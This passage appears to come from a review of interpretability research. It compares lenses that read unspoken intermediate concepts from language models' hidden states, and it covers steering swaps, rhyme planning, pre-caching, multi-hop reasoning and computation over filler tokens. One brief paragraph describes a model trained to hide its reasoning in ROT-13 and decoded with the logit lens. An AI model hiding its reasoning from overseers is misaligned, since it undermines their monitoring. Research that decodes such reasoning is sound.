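so v = Jₗᵀu is the token's lens vector at layer l. One can add a multiple of v to the hidden state to make the model more likely to use the concept, or erase the state's component along v to suppress it.

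A swap exchanges two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the lens vectors of the source and the target, such as "spider" and "ant". The procedure reads the amounts of the two vectors in the hidden state, exchanges them and writes them back:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + α V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the best-fitting amounts c. The function σ exchanges the two amounts, and α sets the strength and is normally 1. The part of the hidden state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

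The pseudoinverse is necessary because lens vectors can overlap. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (2.6, 0.8, 5). The state contains 2 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", plus a third entry unrelated to either. Swapping the two amounts gives (2.2, 1.6, 5). Dot products would have measured the original amounts as 2.6 and 2.2, because each would include part of the other concept.

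A swap with α = 1 only exchanges what the hidden state already contains, so it moves little when the state contains little of the source concept. Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in such cases. In 192 trials on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the intended answer the model's top choice 76 times at α = 1 and 101 times at α = 2. On 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, such as the one about the spider's legs, the swap succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

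### Comparing the three lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts whose unspoken intermediates they knew in advance. The sets cover multi-step questions, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, poetry, associations and typos. Each intermediate is a single token that appears neither in the prompt nor as the model's predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position per prompt.

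Pass@k is the share of intermediates that appear among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer. To avoid choosing a single k, the researchers measured the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If k runs from 1 to 100, an intermediate whose best rank is 10th contributes about 0.5, so moving from 100th to 10th place counts about as much as moving from 10th to 1st.

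The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry.

The researchers also tested whether the lenses' directions affect the model. On multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. Swaps with the Jacobian lens also changed the answer to the intended one substantially more often, in all three sizes of Claude. When the task was to match the model's next-token prediction, the order reversed:

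| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering unspoken intermediates | Jacobian lens | Tuned lens |
| Changing the output by erasing the intermediate | Jacobian lens | Logit and tuned lenses, about equal |
| Changing the answer with a swap | Jacobian lens | Logit and tuned lenses both well behind |
| Predicting the model's next token | Tuned lens, at every depth | Jacobian lens, at most depths |

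In individual readouts, the tuned lens goes wrong by predicting the output where the Jacobian lens shows intermediate concepts. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", and then the answer, "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on the paper's scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. It did contain "Mars", but ranked below the predictions of the output. On a protein sequence, the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts, while the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence.

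Nanda explains this by the difference between fitting a map and measuring slopes. Suppose a middle layer contains "spider" with a strength of either 0 or 1. The later layers pass "spider" on unchanged and also add 2 to the score of "8" whenever the strength is above 0.5. A linear map fitted to the results predicts one unit of "spider" and two units of "8" for each unit of "spider" in the middle layer, so it ranks "8" first. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change in strength from 0 or from 1. Such a change never crosses the threshold, so the slope for "8" is zero and "spider" ranks first. Real layers respond less abruptly, so the slopes for each prompt will include some of the answer, which is why the averaging is also needed.

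The choice of lens matters more at some layers than at others. Between layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens's vectors became much more similar to the logit lens's, with the average cosine rising from near zero to about 0.7. Yet the two lenses still rarely agreed on the top token, and these are the layers where the Jacobian lens most often showed concepts that the logit lens missed. From about layer 62 to 92, their readouts converged, while the tuned lens still differed from both. The logit lens may therefore be good enough for late layers, and Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice.

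### Does the benchmark favour the Jacobian lens?

The team that invented the Jacobian lens also designed this comparison, and some of its rules put the tuned lens at a disadvantage. The intermediate can never be the model's predicted output, which is what the tuned lens learns to show. On associations and poetry, the lenses read positions where the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a good tuned lens should fill its top ranks with punctuation. These rules are reasonable if the aim is to find unspoken intermediates, but a low score doesn't mean the tuned lens has lost the information. One could test this by removing the model's most likely output tokens from every readout and ranking the remaining tokens again.

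Counting a success at any layer may also favor the Jacobian lens over the tuned lens, because a lens whose readout changes from layer to layer has more chances to include the right word than one that shows "red" at every layer. But the same rule probably understates the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. If the logit lens shows "Mars" only in late layers and the Jacobian lens shows it much earlier, both count as successes.

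The erasure test favours the Jacobian lens almost by construction, because the lens's vectors are computed from effects on the final hidden states, and erasing them should therefore change the output more. The KL divergence also doesn't show whether the change involved the intermediate. Swaps are better evidence, because the model has to produce a particular new answer, such as the number of legs on an ant. But a swap could also work because the vectors for "spider" and "ant" already contain "8" and "6". The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly, and found that swapping the intermediates took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers.

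The default recipe also did slightly better than its variants on the same prompts the team used to compare the lenses. If the team chose it for that reason, its score is a little too high, but the variants scored so similarly that this can't explain much of its lead over the other lenses.

Pass@k also doesn't measure false positives, which is a more important gap. It records whether "spider" appears when the model should be using that concept, but not how often "spider" appears when it shouldn't. Someone investigating an unfamiliar prompt doesn't know the right word in advance, so they have to judge every word in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some readouts make no sense to them and that they haven't systematically studied how often this happens. Nanda expects many false positives and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

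### Replications on open models

Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the Jacobians to the second-to-last layer from 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They left out the first four tokens of each prompt because those tokens had unusually large hidden states. They had to write new test prompts suited to a weaker model. For comparison, they also read and swapped the Chinese word for the intermediate and the word for the final answer.

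The multilingual and typo results replicated. The team also counts the association result as a success, even though the scores looked poor, because its test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked much higher than others. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which the team thinks could be due to its own errors or to the weaker model.

On the multi-step questions, swapping the intermediate changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The intermediate swap might have worked only because the vector for a country such as France overlaps with the vector for its capital. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained many such pairs. He still finds the original evidence from Claude convincing, partly because swapping intermediates there worked at earlier layers than swapping answers. The replication therefore supports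 using the lens to read concepts, but it doesn't independently confirm that Qwen uses those concepts as steps towards an answer.

The team also computed a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from only four prompts. This took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and the lens seemed to do reasonably well, though they did few checks. Compute is therefore no great obstacle to using the method, even on large open models.

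*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in a smaller demonstration. It uses Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22–24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. This matches the pattern in Claude, but it is only one prompt, and the writer already knew which word to look for.

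*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the most negative result. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's predicted next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Computing the lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed this. But the lower ranking agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. The post didn't test unspoken intermediates.

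The post's other test, which is more informative, measured how well the Jacobian lens predicts upcoming tokens. In GPT-2 small, it was about 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens for tokens up to five positions ahead, which means it gave them probabilities thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5.0 to 7.3 nats and tended to grow with distance. (The post's summary says that the gap widened in the larger model, but these figures are smaller.) The lens draws on effects at later positions, but it averages over all of them in many contexts, so it can't indicate which word comes next and which comes four words later. A future lens is better suited to forecasting the text.

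The GPT-2 experiments also show that the first few tokens of a prompt can distort the matrix. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the typical rank that the Jacobian lens gave the next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens was still far better. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out early positions made no meaningful difference. It is therefore best to try computing the matrix both with and without early positions on a new model.

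Of the studies described earlier, *Silent Dissent* independently supports using the Jacobian lens to find concepts in open models, while *MicroLens* shows that the lens can miss words encoded in the hidden state.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers matched pairs of lenses for eight models. One lens in each pair is computed with ordinary gradients, and the other, a variant called the R-lens, with a modified backward pass. Comparing the two on the same prompt is an easy way to check whether a surprising word depends on how the gradients were computed.

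## Testing whether the model prepared its later words in advance

Suppose a future lens reads "York" from GPT-J's hidden state at "in", before the model has written "New". One possible reason is that the text is predictable. Articles about Madison Square Garden mention New York so often that anyone could guess "York" without looking inside the model. Alternatively, the model may have worked out that the arena is in New York in order to choose "New", and the same information also helps with "York" one step later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* calls such by-products breadcrumbs. The model may also have computed something that is no use for choosing "New" because it will help with a later word, which the paper calls pre-caching. These explanations make different predictions:

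| Explanation | Forecast from the text alone | Model trained only to predict the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable text | About as good as from the hidden state | Later words are just as easy to forecast |
| Breadcrumbs | Worse than from the hidden state | Still has the useful features |
| Pre-caching | Worse than from the hidden state | Lacks those features and predicts later words less well |

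Planning in the everyday sense is different from pre-caching. A poet who wants to end a line on "light" might write "morning" just before it. If a model does this, its plan for "light" helps it choose the next token, "morning", so the plan could arise without pre-caching. A model can also pre-cache without a plan, for example by storing the grammar of a sentence before choosing any later word. Researchers test for pre-caching by changing how a model trains, and for planning by changing its hidden states as it generates text.

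### Training a model not to prepare

Ordinary training rewards preparation. Attention lets later positions read the hidden state at position i, so training adjusts the computation at i to reduce the loss there and at every later position:

∇ᵢℓᵢ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₁ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₂ + …

Here ℓᵢ is the loss at position i, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient that passes through the computation at that position. In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine trained models using only the first term, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still learn to use earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to help later positions. The myopia gap is the difference between a myopic model's loss and an ordinary model's.

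The first test used an artificial task in which preparation is useful. At each position, a two-layer model receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is x. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small model, so it helps to compute sin(10x) as each number arrives, even though the answer at that position never depends on that value.

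Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary models had errors of 0.003–0.096, and the myopic models had errors of 0.97–1.26. Linear probes could recover sin(10x) from the ordinary models after the first layer. The probes can't have computed it from x, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. The ordinary model computed sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave any given sine a 90% chance of never being needed.

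*Internal Planning in Language Models* also found that how far ahead the hidden states carry information depends on the task. In models trained on text from a formal grammar, the states carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On another artificial task, which rewards working backwards from the end, they carried much more about distant tokens. This experiment measured only what information the states contain, without testing whether the model uses it.

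On natural language, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model gets from earlier positions. The researchers also trained a model that read its earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model, so it did not need to prepare for later positions. Its cross-entropy was 3.26, so preparing for later words raises the ordinary model's cross-entropy on the current word by only about 0.02. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain most of why earlier states are useful.

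The team then fine-tuned Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with both kinds of training. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and the team concluded that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. But all the Pythia models had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so some of the gap may arise because fine-tuning had to undo learned behavior that larger models rely on more. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

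### Separating prediction from preparation

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) test whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones interfere with each other. They argue that if the two tasks compete for the same hidden state, giving each its own state should produce a better model. They insert an extra slot after every token. The state at the token itself remains available to all later positions. The state at the extra slot is used to predict the next token and is unavailable to positions more than 64 tokens later.

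The models had 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and each was trained on 20 billion tokens. The separated design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size, by 0.042 for the smallest model and 0.068 for the largest. It also scored 2–3 percentage points higher on average across five benchmarks.

The extra slots also give the model more computation, which could explain the improvement. The team therefore trained a control with the same slots, but with each extra slot both predicting the next token and storing information for later. In the largest model, this control achieved 0.048 of the 0.068 improvement, so separating the two roles accounts for about 0.02. That remainder is between 0.019 and 0.021 at all five sizes. On this measure, then, the extra computation accounts for the growth in the design's advantage with scale that Monea and colleagues emphasise.

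The two jobs therefore seem to interfere with each other, but only slightly. The 0.02 is similar to the gap that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2, although the two experiments used different data and designs. Most of the runs used a single random seed, but the team repeated the comparison with three seeds at one size and found the same ordering. These experiments don't identify a particular word that a model has prepared in advance. To find one, researchers have used text in which a later word constrains the earlier ones.

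### Changing a rhyme before the model writes it

When a model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could pick the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could pick the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported evidence that a model can plan a later word in advance. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to break the model's computation into features that ideally each stand for one concept. Features for the planned rhyme were already active at the line break before the second line, as *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed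 the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, summarises results from a sample of 25 poems, in which injecting a different word's feature made the line end on that word in 70% of cases. With so few poems, the true rate could be from about 50% to 84%. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, perhaps because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Injection also tests whether a model can follow a plan it is given, which may be more common than forming one unprompted.

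*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a similar example with the Jacobian lens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the hidden state, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

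The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of planning than a correct forecast of "fight". A forecast shows only a correlation, whereas a new final word after the swap shows that the hidden state affects the ending. But if the model had written "the coming light", the injected word might have stayed available until the end of the line without affecting any word before it. The model wrote "the morning light", so the injected word must have affected an earlier choice.

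Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word (what they call forward planning) and to write a context that leads to it (backward planning). For example, a model might represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

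A single changed word is not conclusive, because the swap may have made "morning" more likely directly. "Morning" and "light" often occur together, and a lens direction can include words associated with its own word. In their study of "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen checked for this kind of direct effect by strengthening the features for the coming noun while holding all other features fixed. The article changed much less than when the other features could vary, so most of the effect had passed through them. The same check would be useful for the rhyme swap.

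### Which models plan their rhymes

Maar and colleagues looked for planning in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and used first lines from each. To steer a model from one family to another, they added, at a single token, 1.5 times the difference between the average hidden states for the two families' lines. Gemma 2 9B, for example, normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

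Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. However, changing the state at "wing" may just make the model treat the first line as though it ended in "-ight". The model could then look back at "wing" when it has to produce a rhyme, without having chosen the rhyme in advance.

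The team therefore also tested the words in between. They took each second line, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete the rest. If the model had chosen the middle words to suit a rhyme, it should return to that rhyme family more often than chance, even without the first line. Every model did so, and steered lines returned to their new family about as often as unsteered lines returned to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

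This is good evidence that the middle words favour the rhyme, but a model could get the same result without planning if it writes freely and ends the line whenever a rhyming word happens to fit. The words before the ending would then favour a rhyme because of where the line stopped. Comparing lines whose length was fixed in advance would rule this out. Differences between models are also hard to interpret. When Jacopin repeated the steering method, the vectors' lengths ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier may steer some models much more strongly than others.

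Studies that looked for a stored plan found it in fewer models. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they tested, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced the hidden state there with one from another run, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. In that model, the information moves from the rhyme word at the end of the first line to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the transfer. The other models kept using the rhyme word throughout the second line, so the probe at the line break predicted the rhyme accurately from information those models weren't using there.

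Maar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In four examples from Gemma 2 9B, changing the output of two attention heads reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and the steered wording.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on couplets and found that the models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom plan far ahead. When they steered models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, both kinds of planning appeared and increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster. The results conflict with Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal, but the two studies set different standards. Maar and colleagues measured a tendency across many lines, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for the features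 responsible.

Jacopin's September 2026 study reports a null result for four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the prompt ended at the line break before a poem's last line, and Jacopin injected a word with a different rhyme there. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected "around" but ends on the poem's own rhyme.

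The injected features came from a search for features that directly promote rhyming words, so this experiment could have missed a plan stored in another form. A second experiment avoided this by copying whole hidden states between pairs of poems. The poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Copying the state at the following line break, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The states in each pair differed, so they contained information about the last word, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

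Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed often enough for the copying experiment, and the experiment left the rhyme word in place, where the model could attend to it. The result is therefore strong evidence that this model doesn't store a plan at the line break, but the model may still use the rhyme word when choosing the words in between. Apart from Anthropic's work on its own models, these studies only tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the largest models plan.

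### A sequence of tests

Someone who runs a lens usually can't retrain the model, so they can't easily distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching. They can still test for planning, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. **Compare the forecast with an n-gram baseline.** An n-gram model extends the bigram baseline to longer word sequences. It should receive the same preceding words as the lens. If the lens is no more accurate, there is no reason to credit the hidden state with anything.

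2. **Use control text that is equally predictable.** To test for a planned rhyme, sample many continuations of each couplet and record how often the model writes the target word. Then find prose passages in which it writes a given word equally often at the same distance. If the lens forecasts both equally well, the forecasts provide no evidence that the need to rhyme made the model prepare.

3. **Change the hidden state early.** Copying a state from a nearly identical text is the cleanest method, because it needs no choice of direction or strength. If you inject a direction instead, compare it with random directions of the same size. Check, too, that the injected word hasn't simply appeared early in the line. In Jacopin's test on Gemma 2 2B, injection seemed to raise the number of lines with the new rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720. After Jacopin excluded every line that contained the injected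 word, there were 20 such lines without injection and none with it. For a null result, report the smallest effect the test could have detected.

4. **Check the words in between.** Keep the middle of each changed line, remove the first line and the final word, and let the unmodified model complete it. Do the same with lines of equal length written without the intervention. If the changed lines lead to the new ending more often, the model has chosen earlier words that suit it.

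## Finding reasoning steps the model does not write down

When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a lens may show "spider". The model doesn't write that word, so we can't check the readout against its text, as we can when a lens shows "fight" at the start of a line of verse and we see whether the line ends with it. Researchers therefore start with tasks whose intermediate steps they already know, and use them to learn when to trust a readout.

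The intermediate concept should be a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's output. Otherwise an echo of the input or an early prediction of the answer could explain the readout. The readout should cover every layer and more than one position, because a concept may rank high for only a few layers. The next step is to run control prompts that keep the wording but change the intermediate. If the original intermediate is "spider", a control prompt with "the animal that makes honey" should raise "bee" in the readout and lower "spider". The last step is to change the hidden state, for example by replacing "spider" with "ant", and check whether the answer changes to match.

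A correct answer doesn't show that the model took the intermediate step. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" just because her name and that country often occur in the same texts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, leave out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o were trained on invented facts that no other text could connect. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

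### Questions that take two steps

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the early evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found that models identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, but they found weaker evidence for the second step, from the singer to his mother. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues traced the first step to early layers and the second to later ones. When they copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the wrong answers became right. Some models apparently finish the first step only after the layers that could carry out the second have already run.

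Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had newer models answer questions immediately, without writing out the steps. The questions were of the kind "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Gemini scored the 34% with meaningless extra tokens in the prompt, and Brauer and colleagues report 18% without them.

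*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether a model used the intermediate, which these scores don't show, by swapping it for another. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". For the success rates given earlier (54% in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the two larger models), the researchers picked each replacement at random from the same category. With only 50 questions, a score of 70% could reflect a true rate from about 56% to 81%. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so they probably didn't work just by swapping in part of the answer.

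An intermediate step can be in a different language from the answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers, as well as the answer, 大. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). So directions labelled with English words can affect a Chinese answer, but, as with the Llama 2 readouts described earlier, this doesn't settle whether the model works in English.

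A lens vector might also be only a small part of how the model represents a concept, so the researchers tested which part of the representation affects the answer. For an intermediate such as China, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it. They then subtracted the average for all intermediates. The result is a vector for China that doesn't depend on the lens. They approximated it with a sum of 25 lens vectors, which typically captured 10–15% of its variance, and treated what was left as a separate component. On 90 two-step questions, they swapped one component at a time:

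| What they swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The component made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remaining component | 28% |
| The remaining component, with the lens component held fixed | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore came from the part of the vector that the lens can express, although that part was small. The rest worked mainly by causing later layers to produce the concept in a form the lens can show, since its success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers prevented this. However, much of the rest may have nothing to do with China, so we can't use its size to judge how much of the concept the lens misses. Even the best swaps failed on about 40% of the questions, perhaps because the model reached its answer in another way or the swap was too weak.

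### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Arithmetic suits these tests because every step has one exact value. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", where the steps are 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49. At the last position, the Jacobian lens showed none of these values in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose together and separated around layer 71 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The value 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the same depths mattered for the answer.

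The early ranks of the three values are hard to interpret because they rose together at first. All two-digit numbers may move up once the model has recognised a calculation, so finding 42 in tenth place at layer 50 wouldn't show that the model had already doubled 21. Changing 17 to 18 in the prompt provides a control. The lens should then show 22, 44 and 51, and the old values should no longer stand out from other numbers.

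The calculation can be unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the token the model was about to write. Over many such trials, the result almost never appeared in the readout when the prompt didn't ask for it.

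Swaps are less reliable for numbers than for other concepts. In the earlier trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the lens vectors for number words made up a smaller part of the hidden states than those for the other words, and swapping them worked poorly. The model may process small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't show, or the vectors for number tokens may be inaccurate. Copying whole hidden states between prompts is therefore a safer way to test whether a number matters.

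### Reasoning over meaningless tokens

A model can sometimes solve harder problems if it has more tokens to process, even when those tokens mean nothing. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers could use a row of dots in place of written reasoning to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. The models learned to use the dots only when they were trained with specific and dense supervision.

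*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) applies the logit lens to a similar four-layer model that had to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. In the first two layers, the top tokens were mostly numbers from the problem and its intermediate calculations. Dots began to replace them in layer 3, and in the last layer a number often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model calculates early and then overwrites its results with dots. But about half of the training examples contained written reasoning, so the second-ranked number may only be the model's prediction for that format.

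Large general-purpose models now benefit from filler without any special training. Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with filler (dots or counting sequences) between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two recalled facts, DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because computation at those positions can't use the question.

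One of the sums was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, or 74 + 6 = 80. On problems like this, the researchers applied the logit lens at every dot and compared only number tokens. The first number DeepSeek recalled was clearest at the first few dots, and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the lens still showed both recalled numbers but not the sum, so the researchers conclude that the model recalled the facts and failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence on its own, since a model that is about to write a wrong answer will rarely rank the right one first in its last layers. The two recalled numbers are more informative, because they appear in neither the question nor the answer.

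An experiment tested whether the model uses this information by copying what attention had stored at the dots from one question's run into another's. In each of 500 pairs, the two questions added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, copying moved the other question's answer from 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the systems of equations, copying changed 35% of the answers, but only 6% of answers changed to the other question's. The model therefore uses what is stored at the dots, but it can still attend to the original question, which probably explains why it rarely switches to the other question's answer.

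Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They subtracted each token's average score over all examples, combined the scores from all the dots, and gave the top 50 tokens to a language model, which acted as a judge and picked out the likely values. The best judge found the right values 82–94% of the time. Without a judge, the right values were among the top two tokens in 35–85% of examples. Tests in which the researchers removed the right values from the list indicated that the judge was choosing from the list rather than guessing from its knowledge of the task.

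A Jacobian lens for DeepSeek gave nearly the same results as the logit lens, and was most accurate at the same layers and positions. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order through the layers as when the model answered without dots. But when the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the model therefore seems to do the same calculation as it does without them, spread over more positions, rather than silently work through the solution it would write out.

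A model can also write its reasoning in a cipher. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, which shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They could translate the reasoning by applying the logit lens to the model's hidden states.

### Models that reason in vectors

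Some models are built to do extra computation without writing extra tokens. A depth-recurrent model runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. A continuous-thought model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input several times before it writes an answer.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied lenses to one depth-recurrent model, Huginn-3.5B, and found little evidence of unwritten reasoning steps. The model has two opening layers, four that repeat and two closing ones. The researchers selected 67 problems that the model solved, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and checked whether the intermediate result (6) rose in the lens rankings before the answer (7). Both rose together in the early passes through the repeated layers, and the answer generally ranked higher. The order reversed around the sixth pass in most examples, and the researchers left this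 reversal for later work.

The readout also changed with the layer and the decoder. After the last of the four repeating layers, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", but running the two closing layers before decoding the same hidden state gave digits. After the first repeating layer, the logit lens gave digits and the closing layers gave words such as "answer". With only one of these decoders, the digits would seem to disappear and return on every pass.

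These results don't rule out hidden steps, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. There may also have been few hidden steps to find, since the model solved only 19% of the simple problems. Its accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K stayed below 5% without written reasoning, even with 256 passes. The test of ranks used "the" as the comparison token, which almost any digit should outrank in a calculation. An unrelated digit would have been a better control.

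Small continuous-thought models have given clearer readouts. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with CODI, a method in which the model learns from written solutions to reason in six vectors instead of text. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Intermediate values had a high probability even in problems the model got wrong.

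The team then replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when the other problems had the same intermediate value. When they had a different value, the model gave the answer that follows from the new value more often than after a random replacement, but still in only a minority of cases, perhaps because the original numbers remained in the prompt.

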